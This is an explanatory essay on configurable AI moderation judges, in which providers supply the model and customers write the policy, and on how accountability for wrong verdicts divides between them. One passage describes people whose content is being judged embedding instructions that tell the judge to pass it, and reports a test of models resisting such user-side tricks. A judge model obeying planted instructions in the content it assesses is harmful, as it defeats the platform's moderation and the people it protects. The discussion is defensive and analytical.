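# Configurable AI judges: who answers when the provider supplies the engine and the customer writes the rules

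## How a configurable AI judge works, and who decides what

Online platforms receive far more posts, messages and images than their staff can review, so they use software to pick out the ones that break their rules. Companies that run AI chatbots do the same with what users type and what the chatbot answers. For years this software came with rules already built in, but some AI developers now supply configurable judges, which are models that take a written policy and a piece of content and return a verdict on whether the content breaks the policy.

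A configurable AI judge involves three parties. The provider trains the judge and supplies it, either as a hosted service or as a file of weights (the model's learned parameters) that anyone can download. The customer, called the deployer in the EU's AI Act, is the platform, company or public body that writes the policy and acts on the verdicts. The person judged is the user whose post or conduct the judge assesses. They usually have no contract with the provider and may never have heard of it. When a verdict is wrong, it matters a good deal whether the provider or the customer made the choice behind it, and telling which requires knowing how the tool works.

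### The older method

The established tool is a trained classifier. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains how the company builds the classifiers behind its Moderation API, a service that screens content for other developers. People first settle on a policy, then collect thousands of examples and label each one safe or unsafe under it. Training adjusts the classifier until its outputs agree with the labels. The classifier never receives the text of the policy, so it learns only from the patterns that separate the safe examples from the unsafe ones.

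A trained classifier works well for many purposes. It is quick and cheap to run, and it can be very accurate. But when the rules change, its training labels still reflect the old rules, so somebody has to find the affected examples, relabel them and retrain the classifier. For a sense of scale, *Case as Judge* (2026), a paper on moderation under changing policies, presents a dataset of 50,000 posts in which a policy change alters the label of 10,000.

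A customer who adopts somebody else's classifier also adopts its labellers' line between safe and unsafe content. Three designs give the customer a little more choice, though only among options the provider has defined. Qwen3Guard, a safety model from the Chinese developer Qwen, labels borderline content "controversial", and the customer can choose a strict mode that treats all such content as unsafe or a loose mode that treats it all as safe. *OpenGuardrails* (Wang and Li, 2025) describes a system that goes further and lets the customer switch categories on and off with each request, so a creative-writing site might turn off the filter for political content. *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that lets customers combine the tasks and labels it supports.

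### gpt-oss-safeguard, step by step

OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard on 29 October 2025, which lets the customer also write the rules. A single use works as follows.

The customer writes a policy in ordinary language. LM Studio's *OpenAI gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), a guide from a company that makes software for running models locally, offers a template with definitions of key terms, lists of what does and does not violate the policy, and a few labelled examples. Policies can be short. Triton AI's *Safety and security*, part of the developer documentation at the University of California San Diego, shows the model applying a rule against requests for credentials or secret keys.

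The customer's system then sends the policy and the content to the model together. On its help pages, OpenAI recommends putting the policy in the "developer" message and the content in the "user" message. The separation matters because the content comes from the person being judged, who might include an instruction telling the judge to pass it. OpenAI trained the model to give developer messages priority over user messages, but this protection is partial. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports a test in which a developer message forbade the model to output a certain phrase and user messages were designed to trick it into doing so. The larger model withheld the phrase in 79 per cent of cases, compared with 91 per cent for the general-purpose model from which OpenAI made it.

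Next the model generates a chain of thought, written reasoning that applies the policy to the content, and then gives a verdict. The customer can set the reasoning effort to low, medium or high, trading speed for depth. OpenAI writes that developers, meaning the customers here, "decide how, if at all, to use those conclusions". If the rule turns out badly, the customer edits the text and runs the model again, with no retraining.

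OpenAI had first built the approach for its own use, in an internal tool called Safety Reasoner. It began with reinforcement fine-tuning, which rewards a model for good answers. In this case, the model labeled content under a policy and was rewarded when its labels matched the correct judgments of human experts. The company says this taught the model to reason from a policy to a judgment. It must also have taught the model something about how those particular experts read policies.

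Safety Reasoner checks the outputs of OpenAI's image generator and its video generator, Sora 2, as they are being made. For a new product, OpenAI often starts with strict policies and adjusts them as it learns what the real risks are, which is faster than retraining a classifier. OpenAI has released two models that let outside organisations use the same approach, one with 117 billion parameters and one with 21 billion. The larger can run on a single high-end graphics processor, according to its model card, OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*. Both are open-weight models under a permissive licence, so customers can download them, run them on their own machines and modify them. OpenAI prepared the release with ROOST, a non-profit that builds open-source safety tools. The main attraction, according to ROOST's *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency*, is that organisations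 do not have to adopt OpenAI's rules and standards.

OpenAI acknowledges two limits. First, a classifier trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled samples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard working straight from a policy. On OpenAI's hardest test, which counts an answer as right only if it is right under every policy supplied at once, the larger model scored 46.3 per cent. Second, written reasoning takes too much time and computing power to use on every post on a large platform. Inside OpenAI, small, fast classifiers pick out the content worth a closer look and Safety Reasoner examines only that, sometimes after the user has seen the result. Even so, safety reasoning has taken up as much as 16 per cent of total computing in some recent launches. The older method is still in use, and in November 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a model card for a single-purpose classifier that detects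 images of child sexual abuse, trained separately on its own dataset.

### How common the design has become

Within a year of that release, support for customer-written policies was close to standard in new open safety models. Ponak's *Welcoming Mistral's Shieldstral to the ROOST Model Community* reports that the vast majority of the open-weight safety models that joined ROOST's collection or came out elsewhere in 2026 can adapt to a supplied policy.

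Three of them show how the design has developed. Shieldstral, from the French developer Mistral AI, appeared in August. Mistral AI's *Introducing Shieldstral* describes a call with three parts: an instruction that sets the context and strictness, a yes-or-no question such as whether the content promotes physical violence, and the content itself, which may include an image. PolicyLM, from the moderation company Musubi, followed in October. In *Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models*, Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak (2026) class it as a "decision model", which returns scores for predefined answers instead of writing a response word by word, and say it is fast enough for live chat. CoPE-B-S1 came out later that month. According to Zentropi's *Meet CoPE-B-S1* (2026), it checks one item against many policies in a single pass and generates no text.

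Most of the cost of running gpt-oss-safeguard comes from generating its written reasoning. These newer judges avoid that cost by skipping the reasoning and giving the customer only a number. Some models offer both options. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) describes a fast mode for front-line filtering and a slower one that writes out a rationale for reviews and audits. A platform handling millions of messages will often be able to afford only the fast mode, and then it will have no written reason on file when a user asks for one.

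### One post, two policies

Suppose someone writes "I'll kill you next match" in the chat of an online shooting game. Two imaginary platforms run judges with identical weights but different policies.

| | Policy A: bans all threats | Policy B: exempts talk about play |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of a threat | Any statement that the writer will kill or injure someone | The same |
| Breaks the policy | Any threat, whether or not the writer seems serious | Any threat, unless it is talk about play |
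| Does not break the policy | Reports of threats made by other people | Talk about play, including what players will do to one another in a match |
| Verdict on the post | Breaks the policy | Does not break the policy |

The post violates Policy A because the writer announces a killing, and Policy A applies whether or not the writer is serious. Under Policy B, the post is exempt because the words "next match" place the killing inside the game. These opposite verdicts are both correct, so nobody could say whether the judge got this post right without knowing which policy it was applying.

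A football fan might send the same five words to a professional player the night before a real match. Policy B doesn't settle whether that is talk about play, because whoever wrote it was thinking of video games and never defined the word. The judge will return a verdict anyway, based on how training has led the model to treat words like "play" and "match" and messages that sound like threats. The verdict also depends on what the customer sends along with the post. With only the five words, the judge cannot tell whether the recipient is a footballer or a gamer, but it might be able to if it has the whole conversation.

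### What the customer chooses

The customer's most obvious choice is the rule. The two columns of the table differ in their rule, and no provider had to approve either rule.

With judges that return a score, the customer also chooses the threshold, the score at which content counts as a violation. Wang and Li set out the arithmetic for their own system, and other score-based judges work in much the same way. The model produces one raw number for the answer "unsafe", call it *u*, and one for "safe", call it *s*. The score is

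*p* = exp(*u*) / (exp(*u*) + exp(*s*))

which always lies between 0 and 1. The verdict is "unsafe" whenever *p* is at least as large as the threshold. If *u* exceeds *s* by 0.4, the score is about 0.6. Wang and Li give 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 as typical settings, so a message to the footballer that scored 0.6 would be a violation at either of the lower two and would pass at the highest. A low threshold raises recall, the share of policy-breaking posts that the judge catches. A high one raises precision, the share of flagged posts that really do break the policy. Choosing between them means choosing which mistake to make more often, and it falls to the customer because, as Zentropi points out, every platform has its own mix of content and no single calibration suits them all.

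gpt-oss-safeguard is a little different here. It is built to return a reasoned label, so a customer who wants it stricter would normally rewrite the policy.

When a policy has many rules, someone must also decide how to combine the answers into one. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) tested Shieldstral on a policy from the social network Bluesky by asking it ten questions about each post, one for each type of harm. A post passed if every score was below 0.5. Otherwise, it received the label with the highest score. A customer could instead send every post with two middling scores to a human reviewer.

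The game platform then chooses the penalty. It could hide the message, mute the player for an hour or close the account, and the verdict doesn't indicate which. Providers know that the stakes can be high. Zentropi lists deactivating user accounts among the uses its model is particularly suited to, and suggests running low-confidence decisions again, separately, before taking a sensitive action.

The customer also controls appeals. The judge sends its output only to the customer's systems, not to the person judged. Whether that person learns of the verdict, can contest it or reaches a human depends on what the customer has built around the model. Ponak describes two ROOST tools that can receive the same Shieldstral score: a console for human review and a rules engine that enforces automatically.

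### What the provider chooses

The provider chooses the training data, which determines much of what the judge flags as harmful. Mistral AI's account of training Shieldstral is unusually clear about this. The public datasets it used disagreed about categories and labels, so the company decided how strict to be with each source. It was strict with attempts to trick a chatbot into misbehaving and lenient with data about the quality of responses. Customers took no part in that decision, but it affects all their verdicts. Sometimes a third company's model also influences what a judge flags. Zaratiana and colleagues, for example, had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 generate the harm categories for some of their training data.

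The provider also chooses which languages to cover, and sometimes overlooks some. OpenAI tested gpt-oss-safeguard in 14 languages on a translated general-knowledge exam. At the highest effort setting, the larger model scored 85 per cent in Spanish and 60 per cent in Yoruba. But the exam tested the model in ordinary chat, and OpenAI notes that it does not directly measure how well the model classifies content under a policy. A Nigerian platform with a carefully written policy would have to test that itself.

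It is harder to say who decides what undefined words mean. The customer can always define another term, but no policy defines everything. ROOST's *Does a Model Follow Your Rules?* (2026) describes an October 2026 workshop where participants were to run the same rules and cases through several open models and see where the models disagreed with the participants or with each other. If two judges give different verdicts on the footballer's message under the same Policy B, the policy cannot be the source of the difference. Ponak reports that Shieldstral does better with detailed, explicit policies than with terse ones, so a customer can reduce the provider's share of the decision by writing a more detailed policy, though how far is an empirical question.

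In a hosted service, the provider controls updates. A new version may change verdicts even when the customer's policy stays the same, so a post that passed in September might not pass in November. The change can be an improvement. On Zentropi's own measure of how well verdicts follow the supplied policy, its previous text model scored 0.634 and CoPE-B-S1 scores 0.766. With open weights, the customer can keep the old version for as long as it likes, and the provider can't make it install a better one.

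The division is real, but each side can take over some of the other's decisions. A customer with engineers can fine-tune an open-weight model on its own examples and so make some of the provider's choices itself. Providers, meanwhile, have started to write policies. In March 2026 OpenAI published ready-made policies covering six kinds of risk to teenagers, including graphic violence and dangerous challenges. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) calls them a starting point, urges developers to adapt them, and says that developers are best placed to understand the risks of their own products. It also says that even experienced teams struggle to turn safety goals into precise rules. A small company will probably use the text unchanged, in which case the provider will have written the customer's rules.

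### Three senses of accountability

Being accountable for a verdict can mean three things. It can mean having to explain to the person judged, or to a court or regulator, why the verdict came out as it did. It can mean having to repair a wrong verdict by reversing it and changing whatever caused it, so that the error does not recur. Or it can mean being liable, which is bearing legal consequences such as damages or a fine.

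Suppose the platform with Policy B suspends a fan over a joke about a football video game because the judge took "match" to mean a real one. The platform can explain its rule more easily than the misreading. With a score-based judge, it has only a number. With gpt-oss-safeguard, it has written reasoning, but OpenAI intends that text for developers and safety staff, not general users, and warns that it can contain invented material, including language that does not reflect the policy supplied. The platform would have to write its own explanation without being sure that the recorded reasoning is the real cause of the decision.

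The work of fixing errors is divided in a similar way. The platform can lift the suspension within minutes and add a definition of "play" to its policy. If the misreading persists, somebody has to change the model's weights, and few customers have the staff to do that. The provider has the staff but may never hear of the problem. OpenAI does not receive the data that customers process on their own machines, and it gives no support for self-hosted copies. ROOST promised that the release "can never be withdrawn or rolled back", which protects customers if the provider changes its mind. It also means nobody can recall defective copies that are already in use.

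Liability need not follow the duty to explain or the duty to repair. A legislature could make the customer pay for an error that only the provider could fix, or make the provider pay for the effects of a policy it never saw. A contract between the two can shift the cost from one to the other, but the suspended fan is not a party to it. When the customer writes the rules, which of the duties to explain, repair and pay should move to the customer?

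## The case for letting customers write the rules

The simplest answer is that whoever writes a rule should be responsible for it, and the provider should be responsible only for whether its judge applies the rule. The organisations behind configurable judges mostly argue for the premise of this answer, that the customer should decide. When OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, it said that "The developer always decides what policy to use". Ponak, writing for ROOST, welcomed the spread of such models as pluralism, because "model creators don't have to be the ones deciding what counts as harmful" on somebody else's platform. Neither statement covers who should be responsible when a customer's rule hurts someone.

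Dave Willner ran trust and safety at OpenAI and later founded Zentropi, the company behind the CoPE judges, with Samidh Chakrabarti, who had led Facebook's work on civic integrity. In early 2026, people were using Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress real people in photographs. In *AI is Removing Bottlenecks to Effective Content Moderation at Scale*, Willner (2026) describes making a filter for such requests in about an hour. It worked well on examples pulled from X, though he had not tried it on a second dataset and expected it to do somewhat worse there. He concluded that a platform that still allows this harm can no longer blame the technology and has "decided not to" prevent it.

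The argument is that once a customer can change what its filter catches by editing a document, it is responsible for both the rules it has and the ones it lacks. People can hold this position without believing that all policies are equally good. The Grok case shows that a leading advocate of customer-written rules thinks some customers choose badly.

### Why the customer should decide

Communities want different things, and often none of them is wrong. OpenAI gives the examples of a gaming forum that wants to find posts about cheating and a review site that wants to find fake reviews. Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) write in *CoPE*, the technical paper on Zentropi's first judge, that a site funded by advertising might restrict whatever puts advertisers off, while a non-profit might restrict whatever makes its members feel unwelcome, and that one site may promote what another bans.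 Members of a wine forum share pictures that a forum for recovering alcoholics would want to keep out, and no provider could write one rule on alcohol that suits both. The argument is strong for topic and tone, but it gets weaker when the harm falls on outsiders, since the members of a forum that trades undressed photographs of strangers might all be happy with its rules.

The customer also knows things the provider does not. Someone who runs a football site knows which insults are a running joke between two sets of fans. At a hackathon that ROOST, OpenAI and the model-hosting company Hugging Face held in December 2025, 75 people tried open safety models. In *Open Collaboration in Action*, Chang, Jernite and Shen list a project that tested policies and prompts in languages other than English, particularly for humanitarian aid. An aid agency is far more likely than an AI laboratory to know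 what a threat sounds like in the places where the agency works. But that knowledge helps only if the agency writes it into the policy or sends it with the post.

People can also read a written policy and argue with it, whereas a trained classifier gives them no such text. Chakrabarti and colleagues expect explicit policies to make the criteria transparent and increase accountability. A user or journalist could point to the sentence a post was judged to violate and explain what is wrong with it, and the customer could change that sentence the same day. With an open-weight judge, an outsider who had the policy and the post could rerun the judge on them. All this assumes that the judge follows the text, which is still an open question.

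If customers don't write the rules, the few laboratories that can afford to train good models probably will. Hugging Face's *Toward Community-Governed Safety* (2025) warns that when only a handful of actors design the rules, their blind spots become systemic and users can't see, contest or repair the failures. ROOST wants organisations to "self-determine", and Pierre Stock of Mistral AI, whom Ponak quotes, calls for "sovereign" safety tools. Providers also gain from this argument, since a company that leaves the rules to its customers has fewer angry users, but that doesn't make the argument wrong. If thousands of sites in dozens of countries all applied one company's rule on political insults, that would be worrying however good the rule was.

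Hugging Face wrote that with gpt-oss-safeguard, "transparency has reached the technical layer, but not yet the normative one", because OpenAI had released the model but not the policies and examples that guide its own safety systems.

### What happened on earlier platforms

Reddit let communities write their own rules long before configurable judges existed. It has over 100,000 active communities, called subreddits, according to *Post Guidance for Online Communities* (2024). Paid administrators govern the whole site, but volunteer moderators run each subreddit and have "an enormous amount of latitude" over its rules, according to *Exit, Voice, and Institutional Change in Reddit* (2026). The moderators also operate Reddit's main moderation tool, AutoModerator, which removes or flags posts that meet conditions they have set. It saves them work, but they often have to review what it caught and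 deal with complaints.

Subreddits cover a wide range of topics, but their rules vary less than one might expect. *The Bureaucratization of the Internet* (2026) tracked the kinds of rules that subreddits adopted between 2011 and 2023. In the largest group, of 634 subreddits, the typical community adopted a rule against harassment early and rarely moved away from it. People may broadly agree about harassment, in which case a standard rule would do less damage than pluralists fear. Or founders may copy rules from other subreddits and never revisit them. However, the study sorts rules into only seven regimes, so two subreddits with the same kind of civility rule may prohibit quite different things.

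Reddit also shows that written rules can be hidden from the people they apply to. On r/unpopularopinion, moderators discussed rule changes in a private channel and kept their AutoModerator settings secret so that trolls could not find loopholes. Members were often confused when the tool deleted legitimate posts by mistake, according to *Subreddit R/unpopularopinion* (2019). They could read the rules but not the version the software applied. A configurable judge could apply the same text that members read, but only if the moderators published it, and these moderators had a reason to keep it secret.

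Some of Reddit's rules would also be hard to delegate to an AI judge. The Minecraft subreddit tells members to keep self-promotion to a minimum, lets moderators remove posts at their discretion after "excessive" self-promotion, and restricts outside links from new users. A judge that receives only the post can't tell how new its author is or how often they have promoted something before. If the moderators copied "excessive" into a policy, the judge would decide what counts as excessive, a decision the moderators had reserved for themselves.

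Bluesky gives readers more of the choice. Services called labelers attach labels such as "rude" or "threat" to posts and accounts, and each reader decides which labelers to subscribe to and what happens to labelled posts. *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?* (2026) explains that anyone can run a moderation service. Independent labelers therefore write their own rules and run their own tools. Bluesky opened the system to outsiders on 15 March 2024, and *Looking AT the Blue Skies of Bluesky* (2024) found that 62 accounts had announced themselves as labelers by 1 May, which suggests that people will run their own moderation if a platform lets them.

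But their labels are added to moderation that Bluesky controls. The company's own moderation service applies by default, according to *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026). Bluesky also runs labelers for Germany, India, Turkey, Russia and Brazil to meet those countries' legal requirements, and people who connect from there cannot change the settings. So far only the German, Turkish and Brazilian labelers have issued labels. Even the independent services depend on the company, because a central Bluesky component has to collect and store everybody's labels.

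The design resembles "middleware", which the political scientist Francis Fukuyama and colleagues at Stanford University proposed in 2020. Under their proposal, independent companies would filter and rank what people see on the big platforms, and users would choose among those companies. Each company would write its own rules and run its own software, so neither the platform nor the state would decide for everyone.

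*Middleware for Feed Recommendation in Practice* (2026) notes that few platforms have opened their core services to outsiders in any significant way, and questions whether independent services could compete with a platform's own recommendations. Even on Mastodon, a network of separately run servers, people can curate their feeds only through personal filters and their server's policies. *A Pluralist Approach to Democratizing Online Discourse* (2021) proposed a related scheme but acknowledged that, without legislation, one company would find it more efficient and more profitable to both host and moderate the content. Configurable judges remove one obstacle, since a small filtering company no longer has to train a classifier for every rule. But the company would still need access to the platform's posts, and configurable judges don't give the platform a reason to grant it.

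Google's subsidiary Jigsaw offered customers much less control. From 2017, its free Perspective API scored short pieces of text from 0 to 1 for "toxicity". Jigsaw defined toxicity and trained and ran the model, while each site chose the threshold. Administrators of Discourse forums, for instance, could set the scores at which the software would warn a user before posting or flag a post for a moderator. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that Perspective handled 500 million requests a day at its peak and that publishers such as the New York Times and Vox Media built it into their comment systems.

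Their history of the service gives the pluralists a good deal of support. Jigsaw's published definition of a toxic comment had two parts: the comment was rude, disrespectful or unreasonable, and it was likely to make people leave the discussion. But the people who labelled the training data could call a comment toxic for either reason alone, so the model learned a broader rule than the published one. The same words also got the same score everywhere, no matter who was speaking to whom, and slurs that a group had reclaimed for itself scored too high. In one of Jigsaw's own early evaluations, the sentence "I am a gay man" scored as toxic. A site that objected could only move the threshold, which made the filter stricter or looser for every comment.

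Jigsaw also retrained the model without version numbers or a change log. When researchers rescored a well-known set of test prompts with a later version, about 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed from non-toxic to toxic, which cut the number rated toxic by 49 per cent. After such a change, a site that had never changed its threshold could be enforcing a different standard without knowing it.

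Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as Perspective's last day, offers no direct help with moving to another tool, and cites falling demand for a standalone tool of this kind. Discourse customers already use a language-model feature that they can adapt to each community. With an open-weight judge, Perspective's users would have avoided both the unannounced changes and the shutdown.

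### A customer is not a community

These arguments rely heavily on the word "community". Chakrabarti and colleagues hope that people can become "participatory citizens of their online communities rather than merely users". But the customer writes the policy, and the customer is usually a company. Even on Reddit, where volunteer moderators write the rules, they control who joins their team. So when a provider leaves the rules to its customer, the decision often just moves to another company that is closer to the user. The people judged seldom write or choose the policy. This is the main objection to letting customers write the rules, and the replies to it work better for some people than for others.

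One reply is that users who dislike the rules can leave. That works for hobby forums, where leaving is easy, but it works badly when someone's friends, audience or income are on the platform, which is why a dominant platform can ignore most threats to leave. A driver who gets work through an app loses that work by leaving it. An employee whose employer runs staff messages through a judge can avoid it only by quitting, and someone applying to a public body for a benefit cannot apply elsewhere. Leaving also doesn't help people who learn of a rule only when the platform closes their account for breaking it.

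Users could make the choice themselves, as they do on Bluesky. This protects readers much better than writers. A Bluesky user can pick which labelers to trust but can't control which ones other people trust, so a mistaken "intolerant" label from a popular service may hide that user's posts from everyone who relies on it. Personal filters also do little about harm to third parties. A woman whose photograph someone has altered is not helped by a setting that hides it only from her. Somebody still has to decide for all users whether it stays up, which again raises the question of who writes the rule. An employer who wants to check staff messages also has little reason to let staff choose the filter.

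Publishing the policy is a more promising reply, at least for open-weight judges. If a platform published the policy's exact text, the model version and the settings, outsiders could test the rule on their own examples and see where it goes wrong. TSPA's *Policy Development*, a guide from the professional association for trust and safety workers, explains that companies have usually kept detailed enforcement guidelines private, partly because malicious actors use them to work around the rules and partly because the guidelines change often. Facebook published its guidelines anyway, so a very large platform can evidently tolerate the risk. But a user who reads an unfair rule still needs someone with a duty to hear the complaint and the power to change the rule.

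Given these replies, the customer has a good claim to write the rules when the rules are public and the people subject to them can leave without losing much. A chess forum can easily meet both conditions. An employer that screens staff messages against a private policy meets neither, yet it can download the same judge as the forum.

### Who really drafts the policy

There is also the practical objection that most customers lack the skill to write a precise policy and will copy one. The advocates concede much of this. In May 2026, ROOST wrote that most platforms, especially smaller ones without a safety team, have no library of well-tested policies to draw from. Tech Policy Press' *ROOST Reminds Us Why Open Source Tools Matter* observes that ROOST supplies no universal guidelines either, so each platform has to develop and maintain its own.

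The published advice shows how much skill it takes to write a policy for a model. In *Using LLMs for Policy-Driven Content Classification*, Willner and Chakrabarti (2024) tell policy writers to define each important concept, split broad categories into narrow ones, and give examples of what falls just outside a category as well as inside it. If a hate-speech policy doesn't list the groups it protects, the model may leave out gender or start protecting hobbyists. The order of the categories also matters. Willner and Chakrabarti compare them to a series of sieves, where content that fits one category never reaches the next, so moving a category up the document sends more content into it. Someone reading the policy to find out what it bans would probably not notice this effect.

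They admit that the resulting documents can be onerous to write and maintain, and so repetitive that people find them hard to read, which complicates the claim that anyone can read and contest a written policy. Their advice dates from January 2024 and concerned general-purpose models. Judges built for the job may be easier to write for, but the guidance for gpt-oss-safeguard is still demanding. *GPT‑OSS‑Safeguard*, a tutorial on writing policies for the model, recommends 400 to 600 tokens, or roughly 300 to 450 words, even though the model can give reasonable results with policies of around 10,000 tokens. It also warns against qualifiers such as "generally" and "usually", which are common in ordinary rules.

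*CoPE* cites *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025) for the finding that when models are given a policy directly, slight changes in its phrasing produce inconsistent results. Two customers who intend the same rule but word it differently could therefore end up enforcing different rules.

Zentropi's founders have spent much of their careers on content rules, and they still needed an elaborate procedure to write clear ones. To produce the policies for training CoPE, their team wrote a draft and had a language model reword it without changing the meaning. An AI labelling tool then applied both versions to the same posts, and people examined only the posts whose labels differed. The team revised the draft and repeated the process until the two sets of labels matched with an F1 score above 0.9 (F1 combines precision and recall in one figure from 0 to 1).

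A volunteer moderator with a day job won't do this. Some rules might fail the test anyway. Willner's example is "this feels creepy," which a machine may be unable to interpret. A community that cares about creepiness has to define it or leave those cases to people.

Many customers will therefore start from a template, and many are available. ROOST hosts "policy packs", which include OpenAI's policies for teenagers and the Christchurch Call Foundation's policy on terrorist and violent extremist content, and it made access to sample policies a focus for 2026. LiteLLM's *Policy Templates*, the documentation for a tool that companies use to manage AI models, describes ready-made sets of filters that a customer can deploy with one click, including one called "HR Compliance". IFTAS, a non-profit that supports moderators of independent social networks, publishes ready-to-use community rules. It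 describes them as relatively unopinionated but also as firmly rooted in its own moderation values, and these descriptions are hard to reconcile.

When a customer uses a template unchanged, the template's author decides what is allowed. Sometimes that is the purpose. Common Sense Media, a non-profit concerned with children and media, advised on OpenAI's teen policies. Its head of AI, Robbie Torney, says in OpenAI's announcement that the policies help to set "a meaningful safety floor across the ecosystem". That may well be good for teenagers, but the more sites adopt the policies unchanged, the closer they come to having a single company's rules applied everywhere.

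AI tools can now draft the rules too. For the Grok filter, Willner described what he wanted to catch and supplied examples, and Zentropi's system wrote a policy that also covered subtler patterns he had not specified. In *Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction*, Wu, Liu and colleagues present a system that searches the web and drafts a full moderation policy from a little information about the subject. This is a great help to someone like Willner, who can tell whether the additions are right. A customer without that experience may accept them all and end up with some rules that nobody at the company has thought about.

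Defenders can fairly reply that a template is still better than a rule hidden in a classifier, because the customer can read it, change it, and choose among authors with different outlooks. But the size of that advantage depends on how many customers edit what they copy, and many subreddits settled on a norm early and stayed with it, which is not an encouraging sign. A customer that runs OpenAI's teen policies unedited on OpenAI's judge gets both the rule and its interpretation from OpenAI. The customer decides only whether to use them and what penalty to apply.

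## The case for holding the provider answerable too

People who want providers to answer for configurable judges can accept that customers are responsible for the rules they write or adopt, even when a platform copies a policy template and chooses to run it unedited. But they argue that the customer's responsibility does not, on its own, release the provider, because one party can take on responsibility without reducing the other's. If a pharmacist guesses wrongly at a doctor's scrawled prescription, the patient has a complaint against both, because the doctor's carelessness does not excuse the pharmacist's guess.

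There are three grounds for holding the provider answerable too. It contributes to harm by filling in whatever the customer's policy leaves vague, it can foresee some misuse, and it can prevent some harm because it alone can see and fix the faults that all its customers share. Each ground has weaknesses, and each supports a different kind of duty.

### The problem of many hands

In 1996 Helen Nissenbaum, who studies the ethics of technology, warned that computers would make it harder to find anyone to answer for a harm. She drew on the philosopher Joel Feinberg's idea that people are to blame for a harm if they caused it by doing something faulty. The "problem of many hands" arises when many people contribute to a harm. The last person to act before the harm is often not the one who made the important decision, so everyone can blame somebody else. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*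 (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, updates her argument.

The football fan whose platform suspended them over a joke about a video game is in this position. The platform can truthfully tell the fan that its judge misapplied the rule, and the provider can truthfully reply that the policy never defined "play". The people who labelled the training data have never heard of the platform.

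Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, argue that the problem has grown since Nissenbaum described it. She was mostly writing about software that one organisation produced, perhaps with components from elsewhere. Now several organisations run separate parts of a system and pass data to one another, and often none of them controls the whole. They also depend on each other unequally, because a provider can lose one customer without much trouble but the customer may be unable to operate without the provider.

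Cobbe and colleagues want each party in the chain to be accountable for what it actually does and controls, not for everything. Some suppliers have no meaningful effect on the outcome, and the others may affect it to very different degrees, but the paper offers no formula for dividing accountability among them. According to a review of the paper on Jotwell, a site where legal scholars discuss recent work, the many-hands problem has already led some people to argue for strict liability, which makes a party pay without proof that it was at fault.

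Fault is easier to assign with a configurable judge than in most cases, because the policy is a written record of what the customer asked for. If the platform adds a sentence saying that "match" includes matches in video games, and the judge then passes the fan's joke, the gap in the policy mattered. If the judge still flags the joke after several clear rewordings, the fault is probably in the model. This test won't settle every case, but it is much better than having the two companies blame each other.

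### Who decides what "hateful" means

The US Supreme Court considered a related question in *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024), in which trade associations challenged Texas and Florida laws that restricted how large platforms moderate content. The Court sent the cases back to the lower courts, but the majority wrote that platforms make expressive choices protected by the First Amendment when they use their own standards and guidelines to decide what their feeds display.

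Justice Amy Coney Barrett joined the majority and wrote separately about automation. She reasoned that if people at a platform decide to remove posts promoting a certain candidate and build an algorithm to find them, the algorithm carries out a human choice, even if it does most of the deleting with nobody watching. She contrasted this with a platform whose owners tell an AI tool to remove "hateful" content and let a large language model determine what is hateful. She asked whether, in that case, a human being with First Amendment rights has made the choice.

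Barrett left the question open. As the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) points out, she was one of only five justices who joined the majority opinion in full, so her doubts could matter in a later case. But Corbin Barthold of the think tank TechFreedom calls the concurrence "wholly wrong" and defends First Amendment protection for algorithms and AI in the podcast episode *Barrett's Moody Concurrence*.

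Her question concerns the platform's constitutional rights and is not a ruling on who owes what to a user. Even if the platform's owners did not choose what counts as hateful, the provider did not necessarily choose it either, at least not in the sense of considering the post and deciding. But her question is still relevant to accountability, because it matters how much of the rule the customer has actually written.

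A post might read "Boomers wrecked the housing market and I can't wait until they're all gone". If the customer's policy bans "hateful" content without defining it, the verdict depends on whether the model has learned to treat a generation as a protected group and how it has learned to read jokes about people dying. The customer has chosen a topic, while the provider's training has supplied nearly all of the rule. A ten-page policy could say whether age groups are protected and how to treat a wish that a group would disappear. If the judge follows that policy, the customer has made most of the decision.

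Responsibility for the content of the rule therefore shifts towards the customer as the policy becomes more precise. Length is only a rough guide to precision, since ten pages prohibiting "excessive" hostility could settle less than one good paragraph. Providers' advice also affects how precise customers' policies are. The gpt-oss-safeguard tutorial recommends short policies, and a customer who follows that advice will usually leave more to the model than one who writes ten pages.

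A customer who writes a one-word policy has chosen to be vague, and should be held responsible for handing over the decision. But that doesn't excuse the provider, which built a product that accepts such a policy and returns a confident verdict. The provider could instead train its judge to flag cases the policy does not settle and leave them for the customer to decide.

Still, a provider can contribute to an outcome without being at fault for it. If the provider explains how its model tends to read common undefined terms, and the readings are reasonable, it may have done nothing wrong when a customer dislikes one of them. On its own, the fact that providers fill gaps supports a duty to explain how they fill them much more strongly than it supports making them pay.

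### A similar test in employment law

American courts are already considering when a software vendor takes part in its customers' decisions. *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) describes the case of Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, who applied for more than a hundred jobs at companies that screened applicants with Workday software. Every company rejected him, often within minutes. In 2023 he sued Workday instead of the employers, alleging discrimination.

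Federal employment discrimination law covers employers and "any agent" of an employer. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed part of the case against Workday to proceed on the theory that the company was an agent of employers. She read the allegations as describing software that was "not simply implementing in a rote way the criteria that employers set forth" but taking part in the decision by recommending some candidates and rejecting others. According to the law firm Fisher Phillips's account of her ruling, a vendor whose spreadsheet program merely helps an employer sort applicants would not be liable.

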